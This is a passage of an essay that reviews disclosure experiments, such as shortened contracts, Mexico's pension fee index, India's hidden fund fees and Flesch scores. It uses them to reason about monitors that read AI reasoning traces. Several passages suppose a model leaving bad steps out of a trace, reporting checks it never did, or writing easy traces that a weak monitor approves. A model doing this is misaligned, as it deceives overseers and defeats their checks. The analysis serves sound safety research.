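Short texts did better when researchers measured comprehension. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British group that applies behavioural research to policy, describes six online experiments for the UK government in *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The participants resembled the general population in age, sex, region and income. They knew that questions would follow and earned roughly 10p for each correct answer.

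In the first experiment, 1,812 people saw the checkout page of a shop selling a T-shirt. The control group could click a link to read the terms and conditions. Two other groups also saw a box with four key terms, presented either with icons or as questions and answers. The control group answered about 3.4 of eight comprehension questions correctly and the groups with summaries about 4.6, a gain of 33.9% with icons and 36.0% with questions and answers. Putting the full terms in a scrolling box on the same page, with no summary, raised the score by 26.3%. More than two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from showing people the full text instead of a link to it.

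Wulf and Seizov compared short and long texts in two situations. They asked 835 UK residents to imagine buying personalised drinking glasses for a friend's birthday. Half imagined placing the order. The other half imagined that the glasses had arrived too late and that they wanted to know whether they could claim compensation. This second group also knew they would be asked about the purchase. Everyone saw one of four versions of the shop's terms and then answered three questions about late delivery, defects and returns.

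| Version of the terms | Correct answers when buying | Correct answers in a dispute | Seconds reading when buying | Seconds reading in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense text | 1.13 | 1.75 | 65 | 132 |
| Rewritten, well-organised text | 1.37 | 1.88 | 42 | 109 |
| One page with icons and little text | 1.59 | 2.23 | 32 | 45 |
| The illustrated page, then the rewritten text | 1.80 | 2.22 | 66 | 127 |

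The illustrated page helped in both situations, and people read it in about half the time or less. But having a reason to read helped even more, since people in a dispute who had only the dense text answered more questions correctly than buyers with the illustrated page. The monitor of a reasoning model is closer to the person in the dispute, because it reads to answer a particular question. The disappointing results from people who were just clicking through a notice may therefore understate how much a monitor would gain from a clearer text.

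Readers in a dispute spent 82 more seconds when the full text was added to the illustrated page, but they gave no more correct answers. The rest of the text may still be useful. Most customers want to know about delivery, defects and returns, so any sensible designer would put those topics on the page. A question about an obscure clause might have given a different result.

Wulf and Seizov also describe a larger set of experiments by Elshout and colleagues, with about 1,000 people in each of 12 European Union countries. When the researchers moderately shortened and simplified online terms, more people read them, and readers understood them somewhat better. None of these studies shows that better comprehension led anyone to make a better purchase.

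### What readers miss outside the box

An experiment can show that shortening hid a risk only if the long version contains a fact missing from the short one and people who see that fact act on it. The mutual fund study meets neither condition, because the summary included the loads and readers of the long version ignored them. The privacy notices all described the same policy, and the savings and credit card trials only added information. A null effect in any of these studies is therefore not evidence of whether a summary can conceal something important.

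The fifth experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team comes closer. It showed 2,442 people the terms of a monthly mobile phone contract. The control group saw 1,440 words. A second group saw a version cut to about 700 words by removing unnecessary words and redundant points. A third saw the short version with emoji, and a fourth saw the short version with a table of seven key points at the top.

The researchers cut half the words with almost no effect on comprehension, which looks like good editing. Readers of the shorter version scored 0.04 questions higher out of eight on average, with a standard error of about 0.12, so any average gain or loss was probably smaller than a third of a question.

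The table contained the answers to five of the eight questions. People who saw it scored 7.3% higher than the control group on those five, but 6.9% lower on the other three. The full set of shortened terms was on the same page, directly under the table, but many people presumably felt they had already read the important part.

The gain and the loss partly cancelled out, so the total score was only 0.1 questions above the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. The table had shifted readers' knowledge towards the points someone had chosen for them, which a designer who looked only at the total would have missed. Both effects are small, and the split between listed and unlisted terms was a secondary analysis. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that making many such comparisons raises the chance of a false result.

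The readers didn't notice the loss. All three shorter versions made people more confident that they had understood the terms, although none significantly improved their total scores. The table raised confidence most and also increased trust in the company. Short summaries of reasoning traces had a similar effect on readers in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment on a price comparison website's privacy policy, the correlation between confidence and actual understanding was only 0.02. Asking readers is therefore a poor way to check whether a summary is complete.

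The T-shirt experiment found no such loss. People who saw its summaries did at least as well as the control group on the terms that the summaries left out, probably because shoppers in the control group had to click a link to see any terms and so knew little about them. In the phone experiment, the control group had the full text in front of them. Whether a summary appears to reduce what people learn therefore depends on what they would have read without it. Similarly, a developer testing shorter traces would see only benefits when comparing them with a monitor that reads no trace, but might see losses when comparing them with one that reads the whole trace.

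In the Mexican trial, one short, accurate message may have changed behaviour for the worse. It used a picture of a thermometer to show some customers that their risk of default was low compared with similar customers, and congratulated them. Late payments in this group rose by 7.6% of the average rate. Among customers who were told that their risk was comparatively high, late payments fell by 8.2% of the average rate. Both effects faded within a month or two.

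The reassuring message was true, since it compared people only with others of similar age, sex, credit limit and predicted risk. But it left out that the researchers had drawn the entire sample from the bank's riskiest third. Customers who knew this might have been more careful. No version of the message included this fact, so the trial can't separate the effect of omitting it from the effect of congratulating customers.

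### Choosing what goes in

How well a short notice worked depended partly on whether it included the fact researchers later asked about. Including that fact was enough to raise comprehension in the phone and T-shirt experiments. To change a choice, a notice also had to give readers a fact they would act on, in a form they could use, and acting on it had to be easy. The dollar cost of a payday loan met these conditions better than its annual rate, and the prefilled form helped savers more than better rates alone.

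A designer can't reliably guess which facts these are, and an official, standard notice can also fail to convey them. Seira and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lacko and Pappalardo, which found that US mortgage disclosures failed to convey key costs to many borrowers. The more direct method is to test decisions. The designer sets up a choice in which one option is clearly better, gives people different versions of the notice, and sees which version leads them to choose that option. In the mutual fund experiment, the better option was the one-month investment, and in the savings trials it was the better account at the same bank.

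None of these experiments compared a box built from decision tests with one built from expert judgement, so the claim that testing would produce better boxes is an inference. But it follows fairly directly from the phone contract case, where a test of overall comprehension would have missed the loss.

Decision tests also have to cover unusual customers. A sales load of 2% is a minor cost to someone who will hold a fund for twenty years but a large one to someone who will sell next month. A designer who tested a summary box only on long-term investors might leave out the load because it seemed unimportant, and the colchicine check could be dropped for the same reason.

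Another approach is the layered privacy notice, in which a one-screen overview with standard headings links to the complete policy. The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised this format, according to *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*. Microsoft, IBM and other large companies had adopted it by 2005.

The full text helps only if people open it, and few do. Hardly anyone in the mutual fund experiment asked for a full prospectus. On the price comparison website, about 10% of participants clicked through to the full policy. One version of the site hid the summary under seven headings that people had to click one by one. People who saw that version scored 8.2% lower on the hidden points than people who saw the same points in a plain paragraph, although this difference was only weakly significant.

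A small change did get more people to open the full version. In another of the Behavioural Insights Team's experiments, 1,832 people saw a page with a link to a shop's privacy policy. About 16% opened the policy, compared with about 33% when a label on the link said it took five minutes to read. Even with the label, about two-thirds didn't open it, so they missed whatever the first page left out.

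## How sellers respond when a short summary is required

Sellers, unlike the researchers who wrote those notices, often gain from what readers miss, and they can also change the product to suit the form. If customers choose by one official number, a seller can attract them by improving that number, even if the product gets no cheaper. This is the closest human case to training a model to please a simple reader.

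### One number for pension fees

In 1997 Mexico replaced its state pension scheme with individual accounts, and workers chose a private firm to manage the money. *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (Duarte and Hastings, 2012) reports that the government restricted the investments so tightly that no firm had persistently better returns than the others. Workers therefore had good reason to choose by price.

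Each firm could charge two fees. The flow fee was a percentage of the worker's wage, deducted from each contribution. It looked smaller than it was because contributions were only 6.5% of the wage, so a fee of 1% of the wage took 15.4% of the contribution. The balance fee was a yearly percentage of the money already saved. Someone who left formal employment stopped contributing and paid only the balance fee.

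In July 2005 the regulator, CONSAR, introduced an official index that combined the two fees. It projected how much a typical worker would have after one year with both fees, then worked out what balance fee would leave the same amount if there were no flow fee. CONSAR had previously done this calculation over 25 years, during which savings build up and the balance fee costs more. Over a single year, the flow fee dominates. Going by the sensitivities that Duarte and Hastings report, the new index was roughly

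$$I \approx 2.07f + 0.99b$$

where *f* is the flow fee and *b* the balance fee, both in percent. In the 25-year version, the weights were about 0.56 and 1.01. Under the new index, a firm could cut its flow fee by one percentage point, raise its balance fee by about 2.1 points, and look no more expensive.

Suppose fund A charges a flow fee of 1% and a balance fee of 1%, which gives an index of 3.06. Fund B charges 1.6% and 0.2%, for an index of 3.51. Which fund is cheaper for a given person depends on their wages and savings, even though the index makes fund A look cheaper.

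| Saver | Yearly wage (pesos) | Savings (pesos) | Yearly fees in fund A | Yearly fees in fund B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New worker | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Older worker | 100,000 | 200,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Person without a formal job | 0 | 50,000 | 500 | 100 |

The index gives the right ranking only for savers whose yearly wage is more than about 1.3 times their savings. The other two savers in the table would pay more in the fund that ranks first.

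The real rankings had the same flaw. In June 2005 Inbursa had the lowest one-year index and charged 0.5% for each fee. Bancomer, ING and Banamex ranked ninth, tenth and twelfth, although they charged no balance fee and so cost nothing for a person who had stopped contributing. Such people were common in Mexico, where many workers move in and out of formal employment.

CONSAR made firms print a table of the index on the front page of every account statement. Workers who wanted to switch firms had to sign a form saying they had seen and understood it. The share of switchers who chose a firm with a lower index than their old one rose from 40.4% before the change to 63.6% after it. The index clearly affected people's choice of firm, unlike the Summary Prospectus, which had hardly changed which funds they chose.

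On average, the index helped switchers. The share who moved to a firm that was cheaper for them rose from 41.6% to 55.9%, but 22.9% moved to a firm with a lower index and higher expected costs. Duarte and Hastings estimate that switchers became several times more sensitive to the index but remained almost insensitive to what they would actually pay. Even people with no formal job during the three years of the study followed the index, although most of its value came from a fee they didn't pay.

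The firms understood the index better than workers did. Only about 10% of account holders switched in a year, and people who had stopped contributing almost never did. A higher balance fee brought in more money from these inactive accounts, while a lower flow fee improved the index for workers comparing firms. Duarte and Hastings calculated that, under the old index and workers' old behaviour, each firm's most profitable fees were a flow fee of 1.2 to 1.9% and no balance fee. Under the new index and behaviour, they were no flow fee and a balance fee of 1.5 to 3.4%. Firms lowered their flow fees and raised their balance fees in early 2006 and again in early 2007.

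Between June 2005 and December 2007, these changes reduced expected costs by 13.5% overall. Costs fell by 14 to 22% in the top three wage quarters, but in the lowest they rose by 43.5% for women and 50.2% for men. These figures support the claim that most savers gained and the poorest lost heavily, which is narrower than Duarte and Hastings's claim that the firms' response erased the gains to consumers.

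New fees needed approval and didn't take effect until early 2006, so the second half of 2005 shows the effect of the flaw in the index without the firms' response to it. In those months, the median switcher with no formal job moved to a firm that would cost 0.67 days' wages more up to retirement, compared with no change before the index. Because that loss is small, much of the harm to poor savers probably came from the new fees, which a test of the index with the old fees would have missed.

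### A fee taken a little at a time

Indian fund companies had a simpler opportunity, because a rule let some of them charge a fee that investors were unlikely to notice. The market regulator, SEBI, applied the rule from April 2006 with the stated aim of transparency. Open-end funds, which accept new money at any time, had to charge an entry load, which comes out of the investment on the first day. Closed-end funds, which in this case accepted money only at the start, had to charge "initial issue expenses" instead and could spread them over several years.

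Suppose an investor puts in 100 rupees and the fee is 6%. With an entry load, the first statement shows 94 rupees. If the fund charges the fee as issue expenses instead, it takes about 0.005 rupees a day for three years, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Advertisements for closed-end funds typically promised no entry load, and the issue expenses appeared only in the later pages of the offer document.

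Anagol and Kim (2010), in *The Impact of Shrouded Fees*, found that companies started two closed-end funds in the 66 months before the rule and 45 in the 22 months it lasted, collecting $7.6 billion with those 45. In January 2008 SEBI made new closed-end funds charge entry loads too, and companies started none in the next 20 months. The maximum fee was 6% under both rules, so companies could have kept charging the same amount openly, but they seem to have expected that nobody would pay it.

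The closed-end funds charged about 6%, compared with 1.75% for open-end funds, and performed slightly worse. Anagol and Kim considered whether investors preferred to pay later, but an investor would have to discount future payments by more than 200% a year to choose 6% spread across three years instead of a typical entry load of 2.25%. They put investors' total loss at about $500 million, which looks high because the difference in fees on $7.6 billion is about $320 million. Even $320 million is a large loss from a change in how a fee is collected.

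The companies moved the cost to where readers were least likely to see it. This wasn't strictly an omission, since the fee was still in the documents.

### When an honest seller still misleads

A seller who follows the rules honestly can also mislead customers if the regulator's form is itself misleading. The European Union's key information document, or KID, is an example. Sellers of packaged investments, such as funds and insurance policies whose value depends on other assets, must give it to retail customers. It has a fixed layout and a limit of three pages. It must include performance scenarios, which estimate what the customer might get back in bad, middling and good conditions.

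Under the original rules, which applied from 2018, a typical fund calculated these estimates from its returns over roughly the previous five years. Leaving out some small statistical corrections, an investment held for *T* years would grow by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\right)T + z\,\sigma\sqrt{T}\right)$$

Here *m* is the average yearly return in the past data and σ measures how much returns varied. The value of *z* is 0 for the moderate scenario, 1.28 for the favourable one and −1.28 for the unfavourable one. The unfavourable scenario is meant to mark the boundary of the worst tenth of outcomes. A separate stress scenario used the most volatile parts of the data.

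Suppose a fund has just had five good years, with *m* at 12% and σ at 10%. The moderate scenario for the next five years is a gain of 78%, and the "unfavourable" one is a gain of 33%. If the fund's average return had been zero, the unfavourable scenario would be a loss of 27%. The document therefore makes the fund look safest after a long rise in prices, when a customer may most need a warning. The figures depend on the assumption that the next five years will resemble the last five, and a customer who understood this might decide differently.

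EU financial supervisors proposed changes to the scenarios. WatersTechnology's *Industry Lukewarm on 'Quick Fixes' to PRIIPs Rules* reports that many feared the figures would remain misleading and expose providers to claims of mis-selling. This gave firms a reason to object even to figures that flattered their products. They couldn't fix the problem by being more candid, because the law prescribed the calculation.

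Reform has been slow in the EU. In December 2025, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, announced a deal on new rules for retail investors. The deal would add a "Product at a glance" section to the KID and let sellers present its information in layers, according to the law firm Linklaters. RegTech Analyst's *New EU rules target mis-selling and finfluencers in investing* describes a requirement for more forward-looking scenarios based on realistic assumptions.

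On 12 November 2026, however, the Parliament voted against new protection and transparency rules for retail investors. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* (2026) reports that approval had seemed a formality, but members objected that the rules had too much bureaucracy and too little protection. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists the KID amendments, a separate proposal, among the votes at the same session. Most of the planned changes would in any case have applied only 30 months after publication, so customers will be reading the existing document for some time.

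The UK is replacing its version of the KID with a more flexible product summary. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the final rules in *Supporting informed decision making* (2025). Firms have been able to use either document since April 2026, and the new rules apply fully from 8 June 2027. Firms will have considerable freedom over the design, but the FCA has standardised the information on costs, risk and return, and past performance.

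One of the new standard figures, which has something in common with the Mexican index, rates risk and return using ten years of data on how much a product's value has varied. If customers may not be able to sell the product quickly, at least one point must be added to its score, unless it already scores nine, as Linklaters explains. Two products can therefore receive the same score for different reasons, and someone who may need the money next year would have to look beyond the score to find out which one is hard to sell.

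### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a theoretical reason to expect sellers to reveal more than the law requires. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it to the buyer at no cost or say nothing.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average quality of 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or higher would then gain by revealing it. Buyers who understood this would conclude that a silent seller had at most a 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would speak up too. In general, if the silent sellers are those with qualities from 1 to *k*, buyers will assume

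$$\frac{1+k}{2}$$

which is less than *k* whenever *k* is above 1. The best of the silent sellers always has a reason to speak, and in the end only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by it. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers can then treat silence as proof of the worst quality.

The argument holds only if sellers can't lie, revealing the truth costs nothing, and buyers know what the seller could have revealed and are suspicious enough when it is missing. The Indian closed-end funds suggest that real buyers don't meet the last condition. Of the 42 funds whose fees Anagol and Kim could find, 22 gave no estimate and stated only that expenses wouldn't exceed 6%. Investors still put money into these funds, even though, as Anagol and Kim point out, a company planning to charge less would have had good reason to say so.

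In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then tried to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Play came close to full unravelling only when receivers learned the true number after each round.

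Marking down a model's answers when they include no interaction check reflects the same suspicion. But the argument for unravelling doesn't apply to the model, because it can report a check it never did, and the senders in this game could not lie about the number.

### Truthful but needlessly hard

A law can require sellers to disclose information and still let them make it hard to understand. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, studied this with 294 people who each played 30 rounds of a game. In each round, the sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could choose how complicated to make the report. It could range from the number itself to a list of 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the sum and guess the number.

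Senders used simple reports less often than the logic of unravelling implies. A receiver should take a long list as bad news, so senders should use simple reports for every number except possibly the lowest. But more than 72% of reports had at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, while more than 72% had at most five when it was 9 or 10. Even for middling numbers, senders used long lists about a third of the time.

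The long lists misled receivers, whose guesses were too high by 1.18 on average when the number was 1 and by 0.94 when it was 2. Receivers saw the true number after every round and improved somewhat with practice, but they kept guessing too high, whereas repeated feedback had largely corrected the mistake about silence.

Most receivers knew that a long list was a bad sign. After the game, Jin and colleagues asked participants for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their answers averaged 2.5, more pessimistic than the true average of 3.6, and only 12.6% of participants overestimated it. Yet during the game, their guesses for such reports had averaged 4.2.

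Overconfidence seems to explain much of the gap. Of the 160 people who also took an arithmetic test, 33.8% thought they had done better than they had. A receiver who hurriedly adds up a long list and gets 7 should suspect an error, because senders rarely hide a 7, but an overconfident receiver guesses 7 anyway. When Jin and colleagues simulated the game, naive receivers alone didn't reproduce the excessive guesses for middling numbers, but adding overconfidence did.

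This is evidence in favour of simpler reasoning traces. A monitor may misread a long trace and rely on that misreading, and a limit on complexity would remove one reason bad steps go unnoticed. The limit would help less if the model met it by leaving out the bad step, which the senders in this game could not do.

### Formats that made hiding harder

SEBI's second rule is the clearest case here of a standard format that stopped sellers from obscuring a cost. It made every new fund take its initial fee in the same visible way, and companies stopped launching the expensive funds, even though the rule didn't lower the maximum fee or ban closed-end funds. Anagol and Kim caution that investors may have moved to other products with hidden fees, such as some life insurance policies, so the rule may not have left them better off.

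In *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity*, Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton asked Mexican pension savers to make hypothetical choices between funds. When the researchers showed fees in pesos instead of yearly percentages, people with little financial knowledge paid much more attention to fees and chose cheaper funds on average. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann studied senders who could make truthful reports vague, and found that requiring precise reports improved communication and left naive receivers better off. Jin and colleagues describe a study of an online ticket seller that stopped showing full prices upfront and added fees only at payment. Customers then tended to buy more tickets and spend more on them.

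These formats all cover costs that a regulator already knows to ask about. A seller can still shift effort to whatever the form doesn't cover, much as the multitask model predicts. India later banned the distribution fees that funds used to pay brokers. In *On the impact of regulating commissions*, Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that the ban reduced the flow of money into funds. They think the most plausible explanation is that fund companies kept paying brokers substantial commissions from other revenue.

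## Plain-language rules and the limits of readability scores

Plain-language rules mostly deal with wording and leave writers to decide what to include, whereas regulators in Mexico and India told sellers which costs to show. Blasie's *The Rise of Plain Language Laws* counted 776 plain-language laws across the United States. Researchers had studied almost none of them. Some only ask for clear writing, while others set a minimum readability score. A computer can calculate that score from the text alone, so a minimum score is the closest legal equivalent to a training reward for easy reading.

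### What the rules require

The *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires US federal agencies to write plainly in documents that help people get a federal benefit or service, file taxes or comply with a federal requirement. The Act defines plain writing as clear, concise, well organised and suited to the subject and audience. It doesn't require a particular readability score, doesn't cover regulations themselves, and doesn't give anyone the right to sue an agency that ignores it.

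The Act is still in force, but the volunteer network of federal employees that used to support it has lost its website. According to the Center for Plain Language's *Brief History of the U.S. Federal Plain Language Movement*, the government redirected the site in September 2025 to guides inspired by the network's work but produced without its involvement.

The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) requires companies that sell securities to the public to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of each prospectus in plain English. It calls for companies to use short sentences, everyday words, the active voice, and tables or bullet lists for complex material, and to avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. These principles were still in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, which last checked for updates in August 2026. FindLaw's *New SEC Plain English Disclosure Rules* notes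 that the 1998 rules don't apply to periodic reports, such as annual reports.

Many state insurance laws set a minimum readability score. The *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) require a policy to score at least 45 on the Flesch reading ease test, or the equivalent on a similar test. NAIC's *Readability Requirements*, a chart kept by the association of US state insurance regulators, lists Colorado's minimum as 50 for health and car insurance and 40 for policies that supplement Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. In Colorado, cancellation notices and disclosure forms for health and car insurance don't need a score.

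By contrast, federal rules on research with human participants have required since January 2019 that the consent form for most federally funded studies begin with a short section of key information. For this section, researchers must choose the facts they judge most likely to help someone see why they might or might not want to take part.

### What the Flesch formula counts

Rudolf Flesch published his reading ease formula in 1948:

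$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means an easier text, and most texts score between 0 and 100. Suppose a home insurance policy contains this sentence:

> This policy covers water damage from burst pipes unless the property was unoccupied for more than thirty days.

It has 18 words and 30 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 18.27 − 141.00, or about 47.6. Now suppose an editor deletes the condition:

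> This policy covers water damage from burst pipes.

With 8 words and 13 syllables, the score rises to 61.2. But a family who come home from a six-week trip to a flooded kitchen would now believe that the insurer will pay. An editor could also have kept the condition and written it more simply:

> This policy covers water damage from burst pipes. It does not pay if nobody lived in the home for more than thirty days.

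| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 1 | 30 | 47.6 |
| Condition deleted | 8 | 1 | 13 | 61.2 |
| Condition rewritten | 23 | 2 | 31 | 81.1 |

If Colorado's minimum of 50 applied to single sentences, the original would fail and both edited versions would pass. The rewritten version scores highest, so the formula doesn't favour deletion over good editing, but a passing score doesn't show which of the two the editor did. The score would stay the same if the editor replaced "thirty" with "ninety", which triples the time a home can stand empty, or shuffled the words of each sentence into nonsense.

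An insurer has a good reason not to delete an exclusion from a policy, because the policy is the contract and the insurer would then have to pay the claims it had excluded. If the insurer leaves the exclusion out of a leaflet describing the policy, the exclusion still applies, but the customer doesn't know about it. A reasoning trace is more like the leaflet, since removing a sentence from the trace afterwards doesn't change what determined the answer.

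Insurance Journal's *I'm not convinced the readability laws work* (2019) makes a similar complaint about Florida's law, which regulates formatting and the Flesch score but not what the policy says. A North Dakota law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets insurers leave medical terms and words defined in the policy out of the readability test if they identify those words and certify that the exemption applies. This removes one reason to replace an exact term with a vaguer one. But coverage often depends on the defined words, so a policy can pass the test even if its most important terms are hard to understand.

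Agencies may aim for a readability score even when the law doesn't set one. According to the *2026 Plain Writing Act Compliance Report* (2026) from the US Department of Health and Human Services, one agency in the department asked its teams to raise their Flesch scores. The share of text on the department's website that an eighth-grader should be able to read rose from 3.5% to 16.2%. The rewritten pages included one on how to apply for a nursing scholarship, but neither percentage measures whether applicants now make fewer mistakes. Another agency surveyed its readers, but the department doesn't give the results.

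### What changed in company filings

*Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) studied company filings from before and after the SEC's rule. It built a measure of plain English from the SEC's advice and found that companies had moved towards the style the regulator wanted. This is evidence that a rule can change how people write, but it doesn't show whether the filings kept all the facts investors needed.

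In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, from the same year, Loughran and McDonald argue that the most widely used formula misleads when researchers apply it to financial text. This formula, the Fog Index, is

$$0.4 \times (\text{average words per sentence} + \text{percentage of complex words})$$

where a complex word has more than two syllables. Company filings are full of long words that any investor knows, such as "management" and "operations". A filing can therefore look difficult just because it often mentions the company's managers. The Flesch score has the same weakness, since it also counts syllables.

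Loughran and McDonald propose defining readability as how effectively a filing communicates information relevant to the company's value. They found that file size was a better rough measure of this than the Fog Index. File size may work well for comparing filings that companies have already written, but it would be a bad target because a company could shrink the file by deleting anything, including a warning about a serious risk.

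The SEC's current leaders think companies still write too much despite the plain English rule. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that Chairman Atkins and Director Moloney called risk-factor sections excessively long and defensive, and suggested standardising some of the risks. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked the public how to change the wider disclosure requirements so that they elicit material information without forcing companies to disclose immaterial information. Measuring sentence length doesn't help with this, because someone has to decide which facts are material.

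### Scoring a text by the decisions people make

A text can also be scored by how well people make decisions after reading it. *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) develops such a measure for privacy policies. Two of the researchers work at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the team presented an earlier version, *Clear Disclosures* (2024), at a commission conference.

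In the 2025 experiment, 300 people each decided 36 times whether to accept an imaginary app's privacy policy. For each decision, the researchers named five practices to avoid, such as using location data. Rejecting the policy gave the participant a 50% chance of winning an $8 prize. Accepting a policy with at most two of the five practices raised that chance, and accepting one with three or more lowered it by the same amount. The change was 0, 5 or 50 percentage points, so at the highest stakes, correctly accepting a policy guaranteed the prize.

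The policies described each practice either briefly or in long, legalistic paragraphs. Some covered only the five practices that mattered, while others added ten irrelevant ones. Let *A*(*t*) be the share of correct choices when the stakes are *t*, and let *D* be the highest stakes. In this experiment, where half of the policies were worth accepting, the clarity score is

$$C = \frac{2}{D}\int_0^D \left(A(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)dt$$

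Guessing gives a score of 0% and perfect choices give 100%. If people are right 75% of the time at all stakes, the score is 50%. The formula covers a range of stakes because people who choose well only when the stakes are high probably find the text hard work to read.

Wordiness and irrelevant details both reduced accuracy, and adding ten irrelevant details to a policy reduced it more. The Flesch score reflected only the wordiness, because it is calculated from average sentence length and average word length. Adding ten sentences similar to the rest makes a policy much longer but hardly changes either average.

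Irrelevant details made people reject more good policies, and wordiness made them accept more bad ones. Raising the stakes reduced wrong rejections much more than wrong acceptances. That difference matters for monitors because approving a dangerous answer is usually worse than sending a safe one for another look. These results are good evidence for plain, brief writing that keeps the relevant facts.

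All four versions of the disclosure in this experiment contained the five facts that the reader needed. According to the slides for the earlier version of the study, the team would compare only disclosures that conveyed the same information. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of omitting facts, but its design makes that effect easy to calculate.

Each practice was present in half of the policies, independently of the others. Suppose a policy leaves out one of the five that matter. A perfect reader who finds none or one of the other four can safely accept, and one who finds three or four can safely reject. If the reader finds exactly two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, the decision depends on the missing fact. The omission would barely change the Flesch score, but it lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to about 81% and the highest possible clarity score to 62.5%. If the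 reader assumes that the app doesn't do what the policy leaves out, all the mistakes are wrong acceptances, and the reader accepts three of every eight bad policies.

Bucher and colleagues could measure decisions this precisely because they had chosen which facts mattered. With a real contract or reasoning trace, someone first has to work out which facts matter. If the testers don't know that a fact matters, they won't design a decision that depends on it.

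### A clearer consent form that few people read

A large health insurer planned a chatbot that would send customers' data to Google Cloud. HIPAA, the US law that limits how insurers and healthcare providers share patients' data, would not bind Google Cloud in this arrangement, so the insurer needed each customer's consent. In *User-friendly yet rarely read*, Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022) tested the insurer's consent form and two plainer redesigns on 761 people. The participants imagined having a painful ankle and wanting to ask the chatbot what their insurance would cover.

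After going through the form at their own pace, only 20.9% of participants correctly answered that their data would not always be subject to HIPAA. This rate did not differ significantly between the three versions, although one redesign stated the answer in a shaded box at the top.

The researchers then asked everyone to go back and read the text carefully. This time, 73.1% and 65.3% of people with the two redesigned forms answered correctly, compared with 38.8% of people with the original. The better-written forms clearly helped people who read them, but they differed from the original in several ways, so the study can't show which change helped.

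Many of them cared about the fact they had missed. The share who would use the chatbot fell from 63.1% to 43.6% after the second reading. Of those who became less willing, 46% gave reasons such as the lack of HIPAA protection or discomfort with Google storing health data. Some of the drop may have come from being told to look again, which could make anyone suspicious.

Careful reading also led more people to believe, wrongly, that Google Cloud's employees could look at their data without further permission. The share rose from 21.3% to 53.9%, although both redesigns stated the opposite. Readers had learned that Google Cloud would hold the data and seem to have assumed its employees could therefore look at it.

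In a second survey, of 456 people, Pearman and colleagues compared one of the redesigns with a version that replaced "HIPAA" with "federal healthcare privacy laws". The change made no significant difference. About two-thirds of participants thought HIPAA prevents anyone from sharing health data without the patient's permission, which greatly overstates the law. Some seemed to think they didn't need to read the form, because they assumed any document about HIPAA would promise to keep their data private.

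### Easy texts and confident readers

Text that is easy to read can also make people too sure of their own judgement, which psychologists call the easiness effect. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them.

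Greater confidence may be justified, since people may have understood the popular articles better. Articles for experts also differ from popular ones in more than difficulty. For example, they may contain more of the doubts and exceptions that would make a careful reader hesitate. The concern is that laypeople will stop seeing a need to ask an expert, even though they haven't learned enough from the simple text to judge the claim.

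Readers of the Behavioural Insights Team's shortened phone contracts also became more confident. If weak monitors react the same way, an easy-to-read trace could be risky even when every sentence in it is true, because a monitor that might pass a confusing case to a person or a stronger model may approve the answer when the trace is easy to follow. These experiments tested people, however, and a language model used as a monitor may not become more confident for the same reasons.

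### Rewriting a condition without losing it

Supporters of plain language reply that good writers rewrite conditions rather than delete them. The burst-pipe example supports this, since the sentence with the rewritten condition scored highest. The SEC made the same argument when it proposed its rule in 1997, saying that companies in its pilot programs had shown that documents could become more readable without losing important business and financial information. This is weak evidence because the SEC was judging its own pilot.

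*Read But Not Understood*, a study of how well consumers understand home insurance policies, also supports stronger readability standards. It lists numerical and qualitative standards among the possible ways to improve understanding. Qualitative standards could at least address meaning, which a syllable-based formula can't.

The redesigned consent form is the best evidence for the supporters' view. The original said that the insurer had to share information with "certain parties who are not subject to the same laws". The redesigns named Google Cloud and stated that HIPAA did not apply to it. The first redesign also lowered the form's reading level from grade 17.4 to grade 15 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which is based on syllables per word and words per sentence (Alschner, *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics*). Grade 15 is still college level, but the form became easier to read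 and stated the most important fact more clearly.

Pearman and colleagues also deleted a seemingly important warning that third parties might use customers' information for their own commercial purposes. They asked the insurer and learned that its contract restricted how Google Cloud could use the data. They then replaced the warning with a statement that Google Cloud would not sell customers' health information or use it for advertising. The new sentence was accurate because they had checked it with the company's lawyers and developers. If the contract had allowed advertising, the same edit would have hidden a serious risk and received the same readability score.

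## What happens when training rewards shorter traces

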